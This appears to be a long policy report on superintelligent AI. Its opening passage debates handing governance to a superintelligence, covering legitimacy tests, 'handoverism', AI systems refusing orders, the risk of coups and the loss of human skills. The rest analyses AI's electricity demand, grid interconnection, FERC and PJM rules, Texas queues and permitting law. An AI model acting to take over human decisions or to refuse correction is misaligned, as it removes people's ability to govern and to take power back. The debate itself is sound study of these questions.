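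Critics could say that a superintelligent authority was bound to fail Rost's tests, because he takes them from democratic theory and applies them to something that by definition outthinks every voter. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent authority could pass them. His better answer is to ask whether each failure exposes a fault in the arrangement or a limit of the theory, and he leaves open the possibility that a new theory would be more permissive.

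A more serious weakness is Rost's expectation that people could not follow the system's reasoning. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and people may be able to verify a mathematical proof that they could never have discovered. Rost accepts that the failure in legitimacy would be a technical problem if the system were merely opaque. Some of that failure would also become technical if a superintelligent authority had to give reasons in a form that people could check. He objects that the authority would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people understand. That is probably truer of politics than of mathematics, since no computer can check a forecast of how a tax will change a society, or decide how much inequality is fair.

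### Who decides

The debate reached a wider public in November. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI laboratory told her he saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence. It was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it better than everyone dying. She objects that even the optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own future. Alexander could answer that citizens would keep the right to overrule their AI representatives, but that right would protect them only as long as they felt able to disagree with an adviser that was usually right.

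Later that month Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. It cited a several-year-old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had consistently argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI.

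*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes both statements and replies that a democratic process would first ask whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles it uses to train Claude, but the company decided how to use the answers. In February Amodei said representative bodies might contribute to those principles, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. The criticism applies equally to superintelligence that stays under human control, since the public has not voted for that either.

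Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handing control to AI but thinks the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI. The arguments about coups support his pessimism. If superintelligent systems obey people, whoever gives the orders could become a dictator, but if the systems can refuse orders, the public depends on their judgement.

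That choice is starkest if a handover is permanent. Alexander's more limited proposals might be tolerable as experiments if people could take the power back, but a reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that keeping human institutions in place is probably not enough, because they atrophy. A parliament that had approved an AI system's bills for 20 years would still have the legal right to write its own, but perhaps nobody there would know how. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand to prevent the same loss of skill. A government that wanted to be able to take power back would have to leave some real decisions to its legislators, judges and officers, even where AI would decide faster.

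## How much electricity and computing frontier AI needs

Whoever controls a superintelligent system will need a great deal of electricity to run it. Developers rarely publish how much their systems use, but outsiders can estimate it reasonably well by counting chips.

### From one chip to a whole site

Models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. A data centre full of them needs roughly this much power:

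P = N × s × k

N is the number of accelerators, s is the power each accelerator draws, including its share of the servers and networking, and k is the overhead factor for cooling and power conversion. *Key questions on energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2026) puts k at about 1.1 to 1.2 in the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 in older ones.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it uses over time. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

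In early 2025, xAI had about 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the site needed 300 megawatts that March, including cooling, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Most of the chips were Nvidia GPUs with a maximum power rating of 0.7 kilowatts each, so more than half of the site's power went to cooling and other equipment. *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, similarly estimates that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power.

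Running Colossus at its full load of 300 MW for 100 days would use 720 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Real training runs use less, because chips wait for data, break down or do other work. Epoch estimated that xAI used about 310 GWh to train Grok 4 at Colossus, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

A run that barely reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations would use even less electricity. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the earlier example of 25,000 chips running for 116 days would use about 104 GWh.

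xAI has since built a much larger site nearby. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its computing hardware at 946 MW, its cost at $35.8 billion and its computing capacity at 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 946 MW excludes cooling, so it is not comparable with the 300 MW for Colossus. Adding 40%, Epoch's usual allowance for a site of this type, gives about 1,320 MW, or 4.4 times as much. Even at 30% of its theoretical peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 42 hours.

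By November 2026, Colossus 2 was no longer first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had reached 1,037 MW before cooling. Adding Epoch's usual 20% allowance for cooling brings the total to about 1,240 MW, still below Colossus 2, and Amazon's cooling is probably more efficient. The order is uncertain because Epoch expects one in five estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

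### Extrapolating to 2030

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of the leading AI clusters doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. Five more annual doublings from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025 would give 9.6 GW in March 2030, though this projection depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

| Growth rate | Basis | Largest cluster in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year | The largest cluster in January 2019 (13 MW) and in March 2025 (300 MW) | About 4 GW |
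| 2-fold a year | Fitted trend for leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 9.6 GW |
| 2-fold every ten months | Epoch AI's trend for the largest single site since mid-2024 | About 19 GW |

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with electricity companies, arrived at a similar range. Its *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. A 10 GW run lasting 100 days would use 24,000 GWh, about 5% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

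Construction already under way supports the yearly doubling until 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch's list of planned data centres, should have 2,263 MW of computing hardware by mid-2028. With cooling, it would need about 2.7 GW, almost exactly in line with the trend. Epoch lists only sites where building has begun, and nobody has yet identified a site for the giant clusters of 2030. Companies still have time to build them, since Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in just 16 months.

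### What could break the trend

Each year's new AI chips do about 40% more computing per watt than the previous year's. If a cluster's power also doubles over that year, its computing grows 2.8-fold. These efficiency gains would stop power needs from growing only if developers limited computing growth to about 40% a year, and they have shown no sign of doing so.

A developer that cannot get 10 GW in one place could split a training run across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cables. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Epoch has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Splitting the run would not reduce the total power needed, but it would make the run harder for outsiders to spot.

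Money is a tighter limit. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips, so 10 GW would cost $400 billion to $500 billion. The leading cloud companies planned to invest about $715 billion in 2026, up 75%. That would use almost all the cash from their operations, so construction could slow within a year or two if lenders lost confidence.

The price of electricity matters much less. Colossus 2 would use 11,600 GWh a year at full load. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost just over $900 million, compared with the $35.8 billion it cost to build the site. Companies that have already bought the chips will therefore pay very high prices for electricity rather than leave them idle.

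Companies may still be unable to get the equipment. The IEA reports waits of two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and around five years for gas turbines. Makers of the fast memory that AI chips require can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Companies can sometimes get around these waits. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days, and he thinks American supply will probably keep up with demand. But the whole industry may not be able to do what a few early buyers did, because all the companies need parts from the same factories.

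### Training, everyday use and the rest of the internet

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each equal to 1,000 GWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA. Our World in Data attributes 155 TWh of that to AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh to the rest, which handle things like email, video streaming and online banking. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

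Even these figures for the recent past are uncertain. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. In August 2025, S&P Global reported an estimate by EPRI and Epoch that AI needed about 5 GW in the United States. Epoch later estimated that worldwide AI capacity was about 30 GW at the end of that year. Capacity is always higher than actual use, but so much of it is in the United States that the 5 GW figure was probably too low.

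Final training runs account for a small share of AI's electricity use. Grok 4's used about 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. According to Ostrovsky, developers use several times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. But the IEA concludes that everyday use of AI now takes more electricity than training.

Ordinary chat uses too little electricity to explain the boom in data-centre construction. Google says a typical text question to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours. The IEA calculates that 10 billion questions a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' consumption.

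AI agents could use far more electricity. The IEA roughly estimates that the GPUs alone use 50 watt-hours for a multi-step task with extended reasoning. Ten billion such tasks a day would use more than 180 TWh a year, which exceeds the 2025 total for AI-focused data centres. Agents can also work with nobody waiting for an answer, so the number of people and their free time no longer limit demand. No developer has published how it expects to divide its future capacity between training, chat and agents, so planners have to guess.

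### The forecasts compared

In its central scenario, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity, with AI-focused sites using 465 TWh of it. It bases this projection on expected server shipments, and also models scenarios with stronger demand, weaker demand and greater efficiency. The IEA says shortages have made the fastest growth less likely before 2030, but demand could exceed its projections afterwards.

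Ostrovsky instead extends the current trend and estimates 100 GW for AI data centres in the United States alone by the end of the decade. The IEA's 465 TWh is an average of 53 GW for the whole world. Part of the gap is the difference between capacity and average use, but most of it reflects disagreement about whether factories, grids and lenders can keep up. The IEA's method is better for the next two or three years because it counts equipment that manufacturers can make. It is less useful for 2030, when new factories may have opened.

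Estimates of how much electricity American data centres use agree fairly well for recent years, but projections vary widely. A Harvard-led study by Guidi and colleagues found that 2,132 data centres of all kinds used more than 4% of the country's electricity in the year to August 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report estimated the share at 4.4%, or 176 TWh, in 2023 and projected use of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios.

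| Forecast | What it covers | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest single training run, 2030 | 4–16 GW | Extends a few years of very fast growth |
| Ostrovsky | AI data centres in the United States, 2030 | Up to 100 GW | Assumes that supply keeps up with the trend |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide, 2030 | About 950 TWh | Depends on how fast equipment shortages ease |
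| EPRI, 2026 | All data centres in the United States, 2030 | 9–17% of electricity | Relies partly on announced projects |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | All data centres in the United States, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | Predates the spread of AI agents |

Demand is also concentrated in certain places, which national averages don't show. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI estimates the share could reach 41% to 59% by 2030. Grid operators there face a much larger burden than the world total of 3% suggests.

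### The 474 gigawatts in Texas

Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that by August 2026 data centres and other large users had asked to connect 474 GW of demand to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever served. Requests totalled 63 GW in December 2024.

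Most of these projects will never be built. Data centres made up nearly 89% of the requests in June, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). If that share still held in August, data centres accounted for about 420 GW of requests in Texas alone, while all the data centres in the world used an average of 55 GW in 2025. If the world's memory makers could supply 25 GW of servers a year, equipping the proposed Texas data centres would take more than a decade.

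The queue grew so long because joining it cost almost nothing. A company had only to fill in a form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026), and speculators joined without money or land for a data centre. Serious developers also inflated the figures by applying at several sites while planning to build only at the best one. A company that wants one 1 GW data centre and applies in five places adds 5 GW to the queue. When requests totalled 233 GW, more than half lacked the studies ERCOT needed to assess them, and only about 7.5 GW had connected (BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*).

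The inflated requests then distorted official forecasts. In April ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 368 GW in 2032, but it says the forecast is wrong. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

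A 2025 state law charges large users $100,000 to apply and requires them to disclose duplicate requests and prove that they control a site. The fee alone will deter few serious developers, since a 1 GW data centre costs at least $40 billion. The disclosure and site requirements should do more to shorten the queue.

On the governor's orders, ERCOT has also been surveying more than 400 projects, and 95% had responded by early December. It planned to finish the audit by 10 December. The public may learn little about individual projects, because only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

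Even if developers built only a tenth of what they have requested in Texas, they would add 47 GW of demand, about half of the grid's record. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BloombergNEF thought the audit could delay a similar amount, 49.8 GW of projects. Grid planners have to prepare for an increase of about that size without knowing which projects will be built.

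### Whether superintelligence would need more

These trends describe models designed by people and used mostly by people. A superintelligent system might need far more or far less power than the trends suggest.

Research is one reason to expect demand for computing to grow. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers that Epoch studied, final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. If AI systems did the research, they could come up with many more ideas than developers had the chips to test. Each developer would then have a strong reason to buy more chips.

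The number of copies matters even more. Suppose each copy of a superintelligent system needs one accelerator running all day at 1.5 kilowatts. A million copies would need 1.5 GW, slightly more than Colossus 2. One copy for each of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would need 240 GW, about half of the country's average electricity use. But one chip can often serve many users at once. If 20 copies could share a chip, the 240 GW would fall to 12 GW. The electricity needed therefore depends mainly on how many copies can share a chip, which nobody knows.

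The best argument that AI will need less power is that software keeps improving. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a system that took 10 GW to train would take 1.25 GW two years later. A superintelligence might find such savings faster than people do. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently require a power station, though computer chips may not be able to get near that efficiency.

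Efficiency gains have not reduced AI's total electricity use so far. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Together, these figures imply that AI did roughly 15 times as much work in one year. Lower costs make more uses worthwhile, and a system that could do almost any office job would have many uses.

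Total demand will most likely keep rising, even if the first superintelligent system needs no more power than clusters already under construction can supply. In that case, electricity shortages would do more to limit how many people and companies could use such a system than to prevent someone from building it.

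## How a data centre gets connected to the grid

To connect a data centre to the grid, a company applies to the local utility. The process, which engineers call interconnection, also includes a study, grid upgrades, a contract and a search for supply. If electricity later runs short, the data centre may face curtailment, an order or agreement to cut its use.

In the United States, the federal government and the states share control over how data centres connect to the grid. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants mostly to the states.

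### From request to curtailment

Suppose a developer asks a utility for 300 MW at a particular site. The utility studies the request with the grid operator, which runs a region's transmission grid and power market. The largest grid operator in the United States is PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Engineers add the 300 MW to a computer model of the grid and check that the grid would still work if any single line or power plant failed.

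Suppose two lines, each able to carry 400 MW, supply an area that already uses 300 MW, and a new data centre would add another 300 MW. Together the lines can carry the new total of 600 MW, but if one fails, the other would be 200 MW over its limit. The utility could build a third line, which may take years. Or the data centre could connect much sooner by agreeing to cut its use from 300 MW to 100 MW whenever a line fails.

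The developer then signs a contract. More of these contracts now require the developer to pay for the upgrades even if it leaves. The data centre also needs power plants to supply its electricity. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power-plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. FERC regulates these auctions but cannot order anyone to build a plant.

In a severe shortage, PJM tells each utility how much demand to cut, and the utility chooses which customers to cut off. Utilities usually switch off neighbourhood circuits in rotation, but many large data centres connect directly to high-voltage lines. Unless a rule prevents it, homes could lose power while a nearby data centre keeps running.

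| Stage | FERC and the grid operator | State officials and the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Limited role so far | Utility takes the application under state rules |
| Study | Operator checks the regional grid | Utility checks the local grid |
| Upgrades | FERC regulates transmission rates | State usually approves the route of a new line |
| Contract | FERC approves the terms of transmission service | State approves the terms of retail service |
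| Supply | FERC regulates wholesale markets | State approves new plants and can require utilities to obtain power |
| Curtailment | Operator orders a total cut | Utility picks the customers under state rules |

### Why rules for slow growth fail

Utilities developed these procedures for towns and factories that grew gradually. Peak demand in the zone around Dominion Energy, northern Virginia's main utility, reached a record 25,192 MW in July 2026. At 1% growth, the zone would add about 250 MW of demand a year, spread over many substations, whereas a single 300 MW data centre adds more than that in one place.

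Northern Virginia had this problem years before the current boom. *Dominion Northern Virginia Area Immediate Need* (Abdulsalam, 2022) showed that Dominion expected demand to grow 3% a year with data centres and not at all without them. According to PJM's *Dominion Northern Virginia Area Violations* (2022), the utility had submitted 44 project requests since 2018 to serve 2,050 MW of growth, an average of 47 MW each. Together, these modest requests overloaded the area, and PJM had to plan large reinforcements in a hurry.

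Data centres can now be built faster than the transmission lines that supply them. xAI built Colossus 2 in 16 months, while a long American transmission line can take ten years. Speculative requests lengthen the wait for a grid connection, because engineers may have to redo a study when a project drops out.

### The morning of 22 July

Existing rules also set few requirements for how data centres behave once connected. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, part of a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, badly tightened bolts caused overheating that led to the failure. Safety equipment cut off the line within about a twentieth of a second, then tried several times to switch it back on, as designed.

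Each attempt disturbed the voltage. Data centres automatically switched to batteries and generators to protect their servers, taking 2,970 MW of demand off the grid. The sudden drop pushed the voltage too high, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the net loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. That was nearly 4% of demand on its system, and more than double the roughly 1,500 MW lost in each of two similar events in July 2024 and February 2025.

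Nobody lost power. PJM told power plants to reduce their output and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. But a larger sudden loss of demand could damage equipment or make power plants disconnect too. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres should have stayed connected through such a routine fault, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*.

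No national rule required data centres to "ride through" a disturbance, meaning to stay connected to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards, subject to FERC's approval, but those standards did not apply to data centres. Six days before the event, FERC had ordered NERC to start fixing this, with a first set of standards due by 31 December. These will cover connection requirements and the data that engineers need for their models. The ride-through requirement should follow in 2027, about three years after the first of the three events.

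Rather than wait, PJM proposed its own ride-through rules for existing and new data centres in September and filed them with FERC in November. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called the current situation "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

### FERC's six orders

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to put the federal government in charge of connecting large loads, electricity users big enough to need special rules. He argued that loads connecting to interstate transmission lines were "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction", Latitude Media reported. The argument has some force, because FERC already regulates how most power plants connect to the same lines. But a data centre is also a retail customer, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to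 the states.

FERC unanimously declined to take over the process. On 18 June 2026 it instead sent orders to six regional grid operators, requiring each to defend its rules for large loads or propose better ones. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the orders focused on five issues:

- clear procedures for applying and for studying requests;
- protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades;
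- rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant;
- flexible service for users that can cut their demand on request;
- joint studies of large loads and the power plants that would serve them.

FERC used section 206 of the Act, which lets it replace a rule it finds unjust or unreasonable. It encouraged the operators to submit their own proposals first, under section 205. This let each region design rules to suit its own market but required at least five months of drafting. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose solutions if the operators failed, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

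### PJM runs short

PJM came close to a real shortage two weeks later. During a heatwave on 2 July, it warned large users in and around Washington that they might have to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body. PJM never gave the order. Wholesale power reached $1,139 per megawatt-hour that afternoon, according to *The Record We Won’t Know for Sixty Days* by the pseudonymous blogger kilovar1959 (2026). For the third time that year, the Energy Department had also given PJM emergency authority to call on standby generators.

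Later that month, PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed for reliable supply, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. It was the second auction in a row to fall short. PJM plans for outages on one day every ten years, but a worst-case model commissioned by Pennsylvania's utility commission projects them on more than 13 days a year by 2030, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*.

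On 27 July PJM's board announced a plan to hold a special procurement of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity. The plan would also require large new users to bring enough capacity of their own or face curtailment before other customers.

FERC accepted the basic design of the procurement on 29 September. PJM could offer commitments of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. Buying the full amount at that price would cost almost $1.4 billion a year. But FERC suspended the procurement until 28 February 2027, chiefly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost between local areas, according to the National Law Review. PJM said it would refile by 29 October. Even without the delay, some of the new plants might not open until 2032, four years after the shortage they are meant to cover.

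On 9 October FERC rejected most of the rest. It found that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might discriminate between customers, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. It accepted only a registry of large users, which opened three days later.

Commissioner David Rosner agreed with PJM that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do. He said state regulators had to make that rule, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. His reading fits the Federal Power Act, but it leaves the decision to more than a dozen commissions. If Virginia made the rule and Maryland did not, the same shortage could cut power to data centres in Virginia and homes in Maryland. PJM expects supply to become tight from 2027. It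 has warned that households may bear a disproportionate share of costs and power cuts if the states don't act, according to a newsletter from the trade group Advanced Energy United.

### The November filings

In November, all six operators answered FERC's June orders. Most of their proposals offer data centres an earlier connection if they accept interruptions, but the terms vary widely.

| Grid operator | Region | Main proposal |
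|---|---|---|
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | Joint 12-month study of loads and power plants; three new services for flexible users |
| SPP | Central plains | Interruptible service for up to seven years, and another that cuts users to zero when the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour |
| NYISO | New York | New procedures for loads of 50 MW or more, with firm and interruptible service |
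| MISO | Midwest and part of the South | Standard cost-recovery contracts and a public record of upgrades |
| CAISO | California | Utilities stay in charge; temporary flexible connections |
| ISO-NE | New England | Users who want guaranteed service must bring new power supply |

New England's proposal will test how far FERC's October decision reaches, since PJM had also wanted large users to bring their own capacity.

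PJM would replace three full impact studies with two rounds of screening and a single study, all within 12 months. It would also study new data centres and new power plants together, which makes engineering sense because a plant next to a data centre may remove the need for a new line that would seem necessary if either were studied alone. However, PJM expects to open the first application window only in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. The first results would come in late 2028 at the earliest, months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

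The new flexible services could start sooner, on 16 March 2027. A data centre that chose one would have to show that it could cut its demand within five minutes of an order. PJM would suspend its service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. These services have a better chance of surviving legal review than the October plan, because customers would choose to accept the risk in return for a faster connection. They would not apply to data centres that keep ordinary service.

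Data centres should technically be able to cut their demand on the grid within five minutes. On 22 July, data centres in Virginia cut theirs by thousands of megawatts in little more than a minute, without being asked. An operator can save a training run's progress and pause it, but customers in the middle of a task would notice if their AI agents stopped. Developers may therefore prefer to switch to generators, which keep the chips running.

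### Texas, where the state controls both sides

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT. Because this grid is largely separate from those of other states, FERC does not regulate its rates. The state legislature and utility commission can write the rules for both wholesale and retail power, which PJM cannot do.

In June 2025 Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which covers users of 75 MW or more. The law requires an application fee and the disclosure of duplicate requests, and it also sets rules for emergencies. Large users that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders power cuts. ERCOT can also tell large users with backup generators to run them or reduce demand before it cuts off other customers. The state commission reviews deals in which a data centre takes power from an existing plant, because these could leave less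 power for everyone else.

Large users can also cut back to save money. Texas divides transmission costs according to each customer's demand in the busiest quarter-hour of each summer month, so a company pays much less if it correctly guesses when the peak will come and reduces its use. On the day of the Virginia event, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, served a preliminary record of 91.1 GW without a price spike. In *Load at Play*, Nieboer (2026) thinks some large users were probably cutting back.

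Texas controls both sides but still received speculative requests, and in August Governor Greg Abbott halted new data-centre permits. The first permit after the freeze went to SpaceX's Starbase. A governor who can stop permits this quickly can also decide whose project restarts first, so a pause, like a queue, needs published criteria.

### Bringing their own turbines

A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate power on site by burning gas. Hyman and Tilles, in *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?*, report that in November Anthropic announced a multibillion-dollar purchase of mostly gas turbines for a new facility in Texas. They expect such sites to add perhaps 40 to 50 GW of gas power, but their opinion article gives no source for the estimate.

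On-site turbines avoid much of the interconnection process but still need air permits, usually from a state or local agency. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a new plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally needs a full review before construction. For some kinds of plant, the threshold is 100 tons. The agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. A small turbine without extra emission controls might emit about a pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 100 MW of turbines running all year would emit 438 tons. Better controls can bring a plant below the threshold, which makes the permit process shorter.

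Developers have also argued that their turbines are temporary. xAI began running turbines at Colossus in Memphis in 2024 without air permits, relying on an exemption for equipment that stays in place for less than a year. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025, after the data centre had opened. Because xAI can build a data centre in four months, enforcement that takes a year is a weak check on it.

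On-site turbines can reduce a data centre's dependence on the grid by less than they appear to. A site that uses 300 MW and generates 250 MW may count as a 50 MW customer, but if its turbines fail, the grid may suddenly have to supply all 300 MW. PJM's filing would let a retail customer subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation from its demand, with some exemptions. The site would then count as a 250 MW customer, much closer to the 300 MW the grid might have to supply.

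### The new permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 in November and the House on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Hyman and Tilles had predicted heavy revisions and possible defeat in the House.

The Act mainly aims to speed up construction. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) describes deadlines of one or two years for federal environmental reviews and wider powers for FERC to approve interstate transmission lines. DiGangi's *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (2026) reports that Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, thinks the most important part is the rules on how regions share the cost of lines between them. Disputes over who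 benefits from such a line can stop it before anyone applies for a permit.

For data centres, the Act confirms that states may make service conditional on new generation or limits on how much power a customer draws, but it does not require them to. The confirmation helps after the October decision, because a state that adopts such a rule can now cite support from Congress. FERC must also revise its 1994 policy on transmission prices. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which described the bill before it passed, gives a deadline of 270 days, which would be the end of August 2027.

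The Act weakens some checks on projects, including by reducing the time and grounds for challenging them in court. But Hyman and Tilles seem to exaggerate when they claim that it lets developers ignore air and water rules. The environmental laws that Sheppard lists as amended do not include the Clean Air Act, so turbines should still need air permits.

FERC now has to carry out the Act while deciding on six regional filings and PJM's suspended procurement. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main question is how the commission will prioritise the new work. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* describes a separate bill that would add to this work by giving FERC jurisdiction over connecting loads of 150 MW or more, much as Wright wanted.

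### Ireland, the EU, Britain and China

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had already largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the national regulator decided that large data centres seeking a connection must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand, and must eventually cover 80% of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power. A single regulator was able to impose roughly the kind of rule that FERC would not let PJM adopt, but only after Dublin had been almost closed to new projects for several years.

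The EU leaves individual connections to national regulators and grid companies. Its 2024 electricity reform requires member states to develop rules for flexible connections where the grid is full, so EU law supports the same bargain American operators are proposing.

Britain has one national system operator and one energy regulator, which has made it easier to reorganise the queue for grid connections. Since 2025 they have been replacing a first-come, first-served queue with one that favours projects that are ready to build. Requests from large users still grew to about 125 GW by mid-2025, more than twice the country's peak demand, and the lines and substations take years to build.

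China plans data centres and power together. Since 2022 it has steered computing towards eight national hubs, several of them in western and northern regions with plentiful energy, and state-owned companies build the power lines. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024. Most of that was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum output, but China is still adding capacity far faster than the United States. Local residents are also much less able to object than those in the United States.

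### What is holding up connections

Lack of legal authority is the weakest explanation for the delay. The Federal Power Act already lets FERC approve binding reliability standards for all users of the high-voltage grid. After the first big disconnection in July 2024, regulators could have started writing a rule requiring data centres to stay connected during brief grid disturbances, but FERC did not order standards until two years later.

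Slow construction is the main cause of the shortage. If Congress had given FERC complete control on 18 June, PJM's auction the following month would still have fallen short. The wait for gas turbines is around five years, so no federal order could produce 6,831 MW of new gas plants by 2028. Britain's experience supports this. The new permitting law should help with power lines and plants in the 2030s, but it cannot speed up turbine manufacturing.

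Until new power plants are built, divided authority is the main obstacle to protecting households from shortages. A rule that cuts off data centres before homes needs no new plants, and Texas adopted one a year before PJM tried. PJM's region still has no common rule because the states, not PJM, have the authority to choose which customers lose power, and they have not agreed on how to choose. PJM is the one that can see the whole shortage. If the 13 states and Washington, DC, adopted by the summer of 2027 the same sequence for cutting off customers, they would protect households sooner than any plant PJM can still order.

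## Who pays for the grid, and who decides where data centres go

Most households in PJM's region will notice the power shortage through higher bills long before they lose power. How much they pay depends on cost allocation, the rules that determine which customers pay for new lines and power plants. Regulators write these rules in technical proceedings that few voters follow. Voters have more influence over where data centres are built, and in November 2026 they backed new limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local votes.

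### How the costs reach other customers

A new data centre can raise what households pay for electricity, for the lines that carry it, and for capacity, the promise that enough power plants will be available.

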